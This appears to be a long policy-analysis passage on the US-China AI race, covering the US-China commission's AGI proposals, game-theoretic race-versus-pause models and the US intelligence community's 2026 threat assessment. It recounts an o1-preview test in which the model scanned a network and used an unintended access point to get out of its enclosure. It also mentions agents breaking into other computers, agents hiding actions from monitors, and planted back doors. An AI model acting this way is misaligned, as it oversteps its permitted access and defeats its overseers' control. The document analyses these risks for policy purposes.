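In a box on diplomacy (pp. 199–200), the commissioners wrote that China had attended the British AI safety summit of November 2023, supported an American-led UN resolution on AI and met US officials in Geneva in May 2024. They called this "surface-level engagement" and complained that China would not make commitments on military uses of AI. For example, they noted that Chinese officials had not publicly responded to the State Department's invitation to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. Xi made that commitment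 jointly with Biden the same month the report came out.

The commissioners explain why officers in the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese armed forces, might hesitate to let AI help run a battle (pp. 201–202). China has little data from real wars, so a model could give commanders false assessments or bad advice. An enemy could also poison the data. According to the commissioners, both Chinese and American experts worry that AI could push both sides into hasty decisions during a crisis.

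These risks are self-inflicted and well described. The description would also apply to the Pentagon with few changes, since the United States has no data from a war with China either. The commissioners used it to estimate how fast the Chinese military would adopt AI, but they did not ask the same questions about American command systems.

By the four-step test, the commission named errors in AI-assisted command as a danger, mostly for China. It did not name the danger that an American AGI might act against its operators' will, so it could not assess that danger, assign it to an office or treat it as a limit. The commission's job is to report on China, but its first recommendation is for Congress to fund an American programme to build the most powerful AI in the world. That makes the omission harder to excuse, and the report could have included a sentence on how the United States would keep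 control of that AI. Even the original Manhattan Project had Compton's three-in-a-million limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

The commissioners spelled out the contracts and the purchasing priority, but not safety. They may have thought safety was implied, because nobody wants an AGI that disobeys and Congress would add safeguards when it wrote the law.

### Congress and the Genesis Mission

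Congress did not create the programme in either of the defence authorisation acts that followed, in December 2024 and December 2025. The second act ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, which is a much smaller step but arguably a more useful one to take first.

Officials took up the Manhattan Project analogy more than the Commission's proposal itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright began describing AI as a second Manhattan Project, a natural comparison for him because his department inherited the original project's laboratories. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

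The content is different, though. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, train AI models for science on it, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform and 270 days to show that the platform could work on one of them. The order does not set AGI as a goal, and it would probably be more useful to an energy researcher looking for a better battery material than to a strategist hoping to intimidate China.

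Like the earlier proposal, the order overlooks the risk that AI systems themselves might misbehave. Its security provisions cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside users, which are all ways to keep the wrong people out. The order also has the department look into laboratories where AI directs experiments and robots carry them out. An agent that misbehaved there would already be inside and able to use the equipment.

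### From AGI to quantum computers and data

The commission itself soon moved on from the Manhattan Project idea. Its 2025 report made 28 recommendations, and its technological goal was for the United States to be first by 2030 in quantum computing, which could one day break today's encryption. The report also proposed a single agency for economic pressure on other countries, according to *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The commissioners wanted the agency to counter China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of export controls, which cover advanced AI chips.

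By 2026 the commission's own researchers were describing a Chinese strategy that has little to do with AGI. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary but focuses on manufacturing. It argues that Chinese manufacturers collect data as they use AI, which gives China an advantage that others cannot easily copy. This advantage depends less and less on the best chips, because open models, whose weights anyone can download, take less computing power to deploy. The paper warns that even successful controls on training chips might not prevent this advantage.

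If that is right, the 2024 recommendation focused on the wrong competition. An American AGI programme with priority access to every electrical transformer in the country would not counter a Chinese lead in industrial data until it produced an AGI good enough to make such data irrelevant. As far as its published papers show, the commission has not explained how the two views fit together.

In August 2026 Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, told Reuters that Congress should adopt a national data strategy, which he called "our most important recommendation". Less than two years earlier, the commission's first recommendation had been about AGI. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网, translated Kuiken's comments into Chinese. When he spoke, Kuiken had just led the commission's first visit to China in seven years, and he complained that many of the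 meetings he wanted had not taken place. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in American policymaking and sees little benefit in letting company executives talk to it frankly. This may limit how much the commission can learn about Chinese intentions.

### The 2026 report

The commission's latest annual report, published on 18 November 2026, makes 30 recommendations and marks ten of them as key. Two of its ten chapters deal with technology. One covers how China turns data into "assets and ammunition", and the other covers the AI technology stack, from the silicon wafer to the weights of the finished model. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reported the commission's finding that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. The commission still saw a significant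 American lead in computing power and credited export controls for most of it.

The recommendations on AI concern chips and Chinese models, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Companies that want to sell advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone could use them for sensitive purposes, such as running critical infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) shared the concern and found in the same month that these models were already widely used across the American economy.

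Neither that summary nor the chapter titles mention the AGI programme or the year's accidents with American agents. The full report may well mention them in passing, since a short news item and a table of contents cannot cover everything in it. Still, a renewed call for a Manhattan Project would have been the most quotable line in the report, so the commission has probably dropped the idea or at least made it a much lower priority. The accidents were recent and public, with American companies' agents having broken into other organisations' computers only months before, but the news item reports no lessons that the commission may have drawn from them.

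The proposed permits would be a sensible way to draw such a lesson. An independent examiner checking a Chinese model before it runs a power grid might find a hidden back door, and might also find that the model ignores instructions under some conditions. An American model can also ignore instructions, but Radio Free Asia describes the requirement as applying to Chinese models.

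## Does the case for racing survive the risk from one's own systems?

The U.S.-China commission asked Congress to support a race to AGI but did not set out the full argument for one. The argument goes roughly like this. The first state to build AGI, or the superintelligence that may soon follow, will gain an advantage no other state can undo. If one's own side does not build it, a rival will. No state can accept living at a rival's mercy, so one's own side has to be first.

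The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, a premise its supporters often leave out. An AGI that ignores its operators gives them no advantage over China or anyone else.

### What the premises require

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a June 2024 essay. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) quote his prediction that superintelligence will bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" and ask what would have to be true for that to happen.

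To put rival states at the mercy of the United States, a new AI system would have to arrive as a sudden leap. If it improved gradually, other states could keep up by building their own, or see what was coming and interfere in time. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy an American city in reply to an attack is not at anyone's mercy.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating missile submarines, finding every mobile launcher or making missile defence work. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the state that finished second would have a serious problem but would keep its deterrent, and the case for taking great risks to finish first would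 be much weaker.

The argument also works better for superintelligence than for AGI, and the commission asked for AGI. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which it could do without having invented it.

The focus on China is fairly recent. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people who worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general later came to focus on what China might do if it reached AGI first. The commission offered little evidence that Beijing was trying to. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI study, states that the race "is already on". It cites Chinese plans to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure, adjusted for prices, which it says "could be viewed as" a first move towards a national superintelligence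 programme, though they could also be plans to build data centres without such a programme.

Chinese companies provide better evidence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which applies game theory to the choice between racing and pausing. Rendall and colleagues, like the commission's critics, doubt that the Chinese government is racing. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened chip controls and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

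### The same power on one's own side

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises for the sake of argument. They reason that if superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power, it could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. The more decisive the advantage a system provides, the worse it would be to lose control of it.

They argue that the same assumption makes losing control more likely. A system with a decisive advantage would have to outclass every other advanced AI as well as every army, which suggests that it improved extremely fast, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Engineers who had learned to control one generation might face a far stronger one before they could check whether their methods still worked. A race would make control harder by drawing staff and computing power away from research on it.

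The claim about severity is very hard to dispute, but the claim about likelihood is weaker. If the race argument is right, a system would be able to undermine control, but it would not necessarily try to or get the chance. Fast progress might also speed up research on control, if AI systems can do that research reliably. AI companies are counting on something like this. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, and claim only that it is more likely in a world where racing makes sense.

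They argue that the same premises imply two more dangers. The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that accepted those premises would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. If the rival could spy on the project, it might keep up instead. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, in which case there would be no race to win; if it kept the work secret, which is unlikely for a project of that size; or if its rivals expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. The second danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country, which would conflict with the project's aim of defending democracy.

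Rendall and colleagues think war is a real danger but are less sure of it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over a feared shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis.

A rational state could still choose to race despite the trap, as Katzke and Futerman concede with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival would choose the 10% risk of building over the 20% risk of waiting.

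### A worked example

The following numbers are invented only to show how the parts of the argument fit together. A government can race to AGI or slow down to test what it builds, while its rival races either way. Racing gives the government a 70% chance of being first, and slowing gives it 40%. It values its own safe lead at +100 and the rival's safe lead at −100.

If the government leaves loss of control out of the calculation, racing is clearly the better choice. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, compared with 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 for slowing.

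Now suppose that a loss of control by either side has a payoff of −1000. The chance of losing control is 20% for a system built in a race and 5% for one built slowly. The rival's chance of losing control is 20%.

| Outcome | Value | If the government races | If it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own side leads safely | +100 | 56% | 38% |
| The rival leads safely | −100 | 24% | 48% |
| Either side loses control | −1000 | 20% | 14% |
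| Expected value | | −168 | −150 |

Slowing down is now the better choice, though narrowly. It cuts the risk from the government's own system by three quarters, but the overall chance of disaster falls only from 20% to 14%, because the careless rival becomes more likely to finish first.

The result is also easy to reverse. Racing again scores higher than slowing if the risk in the government's own crash programme is below about 18%. It also scores higher if loss of control is valued at only −300, with racing at −28 and slowing at −52. The two options score equally at −700, so with these odds a government should slow down only if it thinks losing control would be more than seven times as bad as a rival's safe lead.

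People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much worse human extinction would be than a rival's victory. Compton, who set the limit on acceptable risk for the first atomic test, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that thinking like the slogan's could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

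If both sides slowed down, each side's risk would be 5%. If the odds of finishing first stayed at 70 to 30, the expected value would be −12, far better than anything the government can achieve alone.

Roussel and colleagues work out a more general version of this choice. In their model a racing state that wins keeps control 85% of the time, and a state that pauses for maximum safety keeps control for certain but falls behind a rival that races. When the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too if

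C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. W is the size of the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the chance of keeping control (85%), and L is the state's chance of losing if both sides pause. B is the boost a state gets from racing, which shrinks as the outcome becomes more uncertain.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. If the rival races, a similar formula gives almost 9. A mutual pause is therefore stable over a wide range of losses, but in most of that range a mutual race is stable too, so each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

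A race with a clear leader is the awkward case for the United States. A state whose lead gives it an 88% chance of winning should pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. But the laggard should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, since a pause by the leader is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion".

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The algebra is correct. The claim that governments increasingly fear loss of control has weaker support, since it relies partly on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The model also assumes that two states each choose only once and that the contest ends when one of them wins, although the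 loser might well go on to build its own system.

### Strategies that count both dangers

Some strategists who worry about China also worry about American systems. In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five hard problems that AGI could pose for national security: a sudden wonder weapon, a broader shift in power between states, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that act on their own, and instability as states react to all this. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Winning a race might secure the wonder weapon for the United States, but it would probably increase instability and leave less time to deal with the agents.

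*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the confusing period before AGI or in the race itself. Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition "invites disaster".

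Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state that sought AI dominance would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and in the extreme case by physically attacking its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they feared that the project would succeed or that its owners would lose control of it. To keep the threat from starting a war, they want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them.

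SCSP had also wanted options to disrupt hostile AGI, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to China, so an American crash programme would invite Chinese sabotage. Washington therefore has a reason to care about the safety of its own project even if it trusts its engineers completely.

The plan depends on sabotage that works without setting off a war, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that either side could rely on cyberattacks to achieve it. Harris and Harris warn of a worse problem, which is that planting a hidden back door in a rival's model could itself trigger dangerous loss-of-control behaviour and runaway escalation, even though the deterrent is meant partly to prevent an uncontrolled AI.

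Harris and Harris discuss control in the most detail, in a plan for a national superintelligence project. They spent a year on the plan and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Twelve were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, whose estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence typically ranged from 10% to 80%. This is a small, informal sample, and the range is so wide that it mostly reflects how little anyone knows. Still, almost all of it lies above 18%, the point at which racing stops being worthwhile in the invented example.

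They also describe what such a failure might look like on a small scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its o1-preview model by asking it to retrieve text from an isolated piece of software, but a bug kept the software from starting. Nobody had told the model to leave its enclosure, but to finish the task it scanned the network, found an access point that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the text.

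Their proposals would take a national project further through the four-step test than the U.S.-China commission's did. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve a risky training run. A full-time official with deep technical knowledge would serve as a kind of ombudsman for AI control, reporting directly to the project's leadership and holding some authority over development. Researchers who disagreed with their managers about the danger would get whistleblower protection, and control research would get its own share of computing power and staff. Together, these measures would provide a rough assessment, an owner, money and something close to a binding limit.

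But the limit might not hold under pressure. Harris and Harris write that the United States "can't afford to let fear of failure hold us back" in a race with China. They also consider a close finish in which nobody trusts the available control methods, but the public version redacts the end of their sentence about what would help most.

The most recent of these proposals, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS, sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could increase or reduce the power of Washington and Beijing. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, so Stokes counts an accident at home as one way to lose the contest. He also argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. CNAS (2026) introduced the report by saying that AGI's effect on the rivalry had received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the possibility of AGI itself.

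Stokes takes into account the dangers of both rivals' AI systems and America's own, yet he told an online audience that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI, including strikes on data centres.

### A careless rival

Supporters of racing can accept that loss of control would be terrible and use that to argue for racing. An uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence would threaten Americans too, so if Chinese developers are likely to be less careful, the United States makes everyone safer by building superintelligence first. In the invented example, this argument holds once the rival's risk of losing control passes about 27%, while the risk from the government's own crash programme stays at 20%.

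The argument therefore depends on evidence that the rival is clearly more reckless than a hurried American project. That is difficult to show, especially after the 2026 accidents with American agents. A general worry about reckless developers has more support. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one project can cause a disaster, the least cautious developer sets the level of risk for everyone. But beating China would not stop the other projects unless the winner used its lead to shut them down.

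Washington could also try to make its rivals more careful. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues propose doing the same with methods for aligning AI, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes a study of nuclear cooperation which found that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. Helping Chinese engineers apply a training method to their best model would be much harder than publishing the method.

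### Time to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem of control was that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it and use the time to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. This is probably the best argument for racing. If the government in the invented example could race, keep its 70% chance of finishing first and halve the risk from its own systems to 10%, its expected value would rise to −91, compared with −150 for slowing down from the start.

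The plan requires the leader to know how far ahead it is and to stay ahead while it works on safety. Espionage makes both doubtful. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project leaks to argue against leaving AI safety work until the last moment. Ord concluded that even with the security of Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for research on control. Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every leading American AI company, and they write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until that changes.

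Using a lead for safety would also require someone to decide to pause. Many of the company insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceiving them, especially under pressure to release new capabilities. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that intended to use its lead for safety could say in advance which test results would trigger a pause. Harris and Harris's joint approvals come close to this but do not specify the results.

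### Checking on the other side

Even if a mutual slowdown would be much better than racing, one objection is that neither side could trust the other to slow down. China could sign an agreement and keep working in secret, and the United States would find out too late.

Katzke and Futerman answer that this objection wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so only near-perfect verification could hold an agreement together. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table makes sense only if one reads the second state's score first.) On these numbers, holding back is the better choice for any state that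 sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will do the same, so even quite poor verification could be good enough.

The result depends on the score for racing while the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman keep it low because they assume that states want to survive, not to dominate, and that even the winner of a race faces great danger. If that score rises from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that at least one player would choose the higher score.

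Verification also has practical problems. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one and can check it without learning other secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary business, so size alone would not reveal such a project. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms may eventually allow the same work on widely available hardware. Chips that could report on their own use would help a great deal, but Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that the technology did not exist and would normally take years to develop. According to Perry World House, some contributors to the RAND volume consider traditional arms control a poor fit for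 AGI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

The nuclear precedent is discouraging for a country that is ahead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under international control. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. By that reasoning, Beijing might be more willing to accept limits on AI after catching up, which is when Washington would be most afraid to stop.

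In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement to control AI arms and described the contest between the superpowers as "barely controlled" (Ferguson, 2026). In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, but this is still far from letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

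## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessments

Whether a race makes sense depends on how close China is, how careful its engineers are, and how likely an American system is to slip out of control. The intelligence community's job is to estimate such things for the government, and it must publish some of its estimates every year. Section 617 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) requires the director of national intelligence to report annually on the threats facing the country.

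The section of the U.S. Code titled *Annual reports on worldwide threats* requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the intelligence and armed services committees an assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, though the agencies may add a classified annex if it is needed to protect intelligence sources and methods. The duty to report is not limited to foreign threats, so an AI system that escaped its owners in California could qualify.

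The agencies have set themselves a narrower scope, writing in both 2024 and 2026 that they focus on "the most direct, serious threats", primarily during the next year. They also cover some dangers where early attention may prevent something worse later.

### AI in the 2024 and 2025 reports

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) covers AI, biotechnology and stealth materials together in a few paragraphs under the heading "Disruptive Technology" (pp. 30–31). *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) quoted the opening sentence, according to which new technologies were spreading so fast that companies and governments struggled to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

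The agencies also warned of AI's "unintended consequences", but their examples were deepfakes, misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, which are mostly products of deliberate misuse. None of the examples concerned operators keeping control of their own systems. Most of the remaining AI material described China's uses of the technology, including mass surveillance, drug discovery and "intelligent weapons platforms", and Russia's work on deepfakes good enough to fool experts.

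The 2025 report also discussed AI mainly in connection with particular countries, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compared three years of assessments. The agencies described Russian deepfakes and Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, especially against drones. They said China had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

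Defense One found that AI was far more prominent in the 2026 report than in either of the previous two, but that neither the report nor the hearing dealt with disinformation in any meaningful way. In 2024 the agency heads had talked at length about AI in election interference and propaganda, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, told senators about AI-made videos meant to inspire lone attackers. Defense One connected the change to the Trump administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. If that is right, what the agencies publish about AI depends partly on the White House's priorities, and one should not read too much into any single addition or omission.

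### The fifteen sentences of 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives AI its own heading (pp. 12–13), before the parts on armed conflict, space and cyberattacks. In a short preface on AI and quantum computing, the agencies wrote that leadership in such technologies increasingly defines global power, and that they bring risks which "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset".

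The AI passage has 15 sentences. The first defines AI and the second notes that interest in generative AI shows no sign of slowing. The third, which is new compared with 2024, says it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. This combines two worries. Control of the machines is about whether a system obeys, while control of how people use AI could just as well mean stopping criminals from using an obedient system.

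The agencies then dropped the subject. They wrote in the fourth sentence that global leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and in the fifth that other powers' progress is challenging American competitiveness and security.

According to the assessment, AI's influence will grow in every industry. AI has already helped to choose targets and speed up decisions in recent wars. It could also help to design weapons, shape cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and it lets intelligence analysts make sense of immense datasets. The assessment adds that these applications carry risks, which call for "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

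This tenth sentence comes closest to addressing self-inflicted risk, because the applications it refers to include the analysts' own tools. But its vague wording makes it hard to use. "Risk of AI autonomy" might mean a drone that fires at the wrong truck or an agent that resists shutdown, and "appropriately" sets no standard. The sentence is also awkwardly timed, since the agencies had just reported that armies were already using AI to influence targeting.

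The next two sentences explain why advanced AI needs computer chips and call domestic chip production a geopolitical priority for the United States, China and others. The last three are about competition. According to the assessment, America's lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. China is the most capable of these powers and aims to take the lead by 2030, and it is using its talent, data, public money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at scale.

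| Subject | Sentences | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and American leadership | 6 | 4, 5, 12–15 |
| General description of AI | 4 | 1, 2, 6, 11 |
| Uses in war and intelligence | 3 | 7–9 |
| Control of AI systems | 2 | 3, 10 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. If the second chip sentence were counted as description, rivals and description would have five sentences each. The two sentences on control are easier to classify, and they would be only a small part of the passage under any reasonable sorting.

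### Missiles, cyberattacks and quantum computers

A senator who reads the agencies' page on missiles learns roughly how bad the problem is, where it comes from and what to watch. The agencies project that the threat to the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035 (p. 10). They name the five countries whose work on missiles concerns them and cite evidence, such as North Korean tests of missiles that can reach the whole United States. They also expect enemies to fire cheap drones alongside their best missiles to strain American defences.

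The pages on cyber threats (pp. 16–17) rank China as the most active and persistent threat and describe each hostile state's aims. They include an attack on an American medical technology company for which an Iran-linked group claimed responsibility on 11 March, three days before the report's cut-off for new information.

The agencies did not say how likely control of AI is to fail, how it might fail, or what the warning signs would be. The sentences on China are also thin, because the whole AI passage lacks the terms that intelligence estimates use to express likelihood, such as "probably" and "almost certainly". But the China sentences do include a goal, a date and the means.

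The section on quantum computing, which starts on the page where the AI passage ends, describes a machine that no country has yet built, one able to break today's encryption. The agencies explained what it would do to financial, medical and government secrets, called the timeframe unclear, and listed the engineering obstacles that make it so. It is therefore a weak excuse to say that, unlike missiles, an AI that defeats its operators is still mostly a matter of theory and laboratory tests. The agencies could have written a paragraph of the same quality on loss of control, since Bengio's survey had gathered the evidence the month before.

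An assessed version might have read as follows, in invented wording: "During the next year, AI agents at American companies will probably gain access to computers that their operators did not mean them to reach. It is very unlikely that operators will be unable to shut down such an agent. Signs of a worsening problem would include agents that conceal their actions from monitoring software." These judgments could be wrong, but Congress could check them a year later.

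### Gabbard's testimony

Tulsi Gabbard presented the report to the Senate's intelligence committee on 18 March 2026. In remarks prepared by ODNI (2026), she went further than the report, telling senators that humans must remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

In that sentence, the threat is the machine itself, with no foreign government or criminal behind it. She did not specify whose machines she meant, so the phrase could apply equally to a Chinese system that went out of control on American networks or to an American one. Her words "across all domains" make the phrase even broader.

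She next named China as the most capable competitor, as the report does. She then said that adopting AI at scale poses risks even if "China does completely overtake the U.S." The wording is odd, and a "not" may be missing. Either way, she seems to have meant that widespread use of AI is dangerous whoever is ahead, which is unusual for an American official to say in the middle of a passage about China. She went on to cite targeting in recent wars as evidence of what could go wrong on the battlefield.

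The only concrete AI incident she cited was the data-extortion operation of August 2025, which involved human attackers. Defense One reported it as "China-run", but the written text attributes it only to "cyber actors".

### A warning or a formality

These sentences were probably meant as a real warning. The director of national intelligence used part of a short opening statement to discuss machines acting against Americans, and she presented that statement as the assessment of the whole intelligence community. The National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that coordinates the report, had worked on the report with every agency. The administration wanted American dominance in AI, so the politics of the moment did not obviously call for such a warning.

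The sentences on control can also be read as boilerplate. Almost anyone in Washington, including people who want to remove every rule on AI, would agree that humans should stay in control of machines. "Essential" describes what ought to happen, whereas an intelligence judgement is about what is happening or may happen. In the foreword, the agencies describe their role as giving "early warnings and indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities" (p. 4). The sentences on control offer no indicators, so they fall short of a warning as the agencies understand the word.

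The second reading fits the text better. A member of Congress who took Gabbard entirely seriously would still not know whether to spend a million or a billion dollars on the problem, or which agency should get the money. On the four-step test, the intelligence community names the risk but does not publicly assess it, which is still more than the U.S.-China commission did in its 2024 chapter.

Later assessments should make it easier to tell whether the two sentences are a warning. It will be hard to keep calling them one if the agencies repeat them after the summer's accidents with American AI agents, which happened well within the year that the March report was meant to cover. The next report is due in February 2027 from Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, whom Trump has also chosen to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

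### Why the format favours foreign threats

The agencies mostly exist to find out what foreigners are doing. Their satellites, intercepts and human sources are aimed at other countries, and their analysts are used to asking what an adversary wants and can do. A fault in an American model involves no foreign government to spy on or assess. By custom, American intelligence analysts also tend to leave judgements on American forces and policies to others, so even a Pentagon system that misbehaved would be an unusual subject for them.

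The assessments include threats inside the United States, usually when they have a foreign link. In 2026 the agencies judged that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender based in the country. One example was a 16-year-old from Virginia who rammed a stolen vehicle into a police car and tried to stab the officer. The foreign link was that he had consumed terrorist media and wanted to join ISIS. Fentanyl deaths qualify because Mexican cartels make the drug, largely from Chinese and Indian chemicals. A rogue AI model made in San Francisco would have no such link unless a foreign spy stole it.

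The mandate does not fully explain the silence, though. The agencies have assessed harms with no proven adversary behind them before, including possible accidents, and have disagreed in public about the causes. In 2024 they published a judgement on anomalous health incidents, the symptoms that American officials had reported in Cuba and elsewhere. Most agencies found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and they admitted that assumptions behind the early investigation had not held up. On the origin of COVID-19, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought natural exposure to an infected animal most likely, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide.

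In those two cases, however, the agencies already had a foreign suspect, and their assessments have since given less space to other kinds of danger. The 2024 report had sections on health security and environmental change. The contents page for 2026 lists neither, and in the foreword the agencies caution against thinking "that every problem in the world directly threatens us".

The one-year horizon also discourages work on loss of control, which most people who worry about it expect to come later. But the agencies often look further ahead when the subject is a rival. They project missile numbers to 2035, armed conflict to the end of the decade and China's AI ambitions to 2030. Even within a one-year limit, they could have assessed loss of control as unlikely before March 2027.

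The most capable American AI systems belong to private companies, and the intelligence agencies have no mandate to examine them. The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it police powers and internal security functions. Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence work since 1981, counts most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons" and restricts what agencies may collect about them. This is a good rule, since few people would want the National Security Agency to read OpenAI engineers' email to find out whether a model had misbehaved.

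The same order allows agencies to collect information that is publicly available or that the company agrees to give. AI companies publish long accounts of how their models behave in tests, including unflattering results, and academics publish more. The agencies already use such material on other subjects. Gabbard (2025), in *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, told senators that the assessment drew on open sources and the private sector as well as on secret collection. An analyst could therefore read and write about what American laboratories publish, even though the law prevents spying on them.

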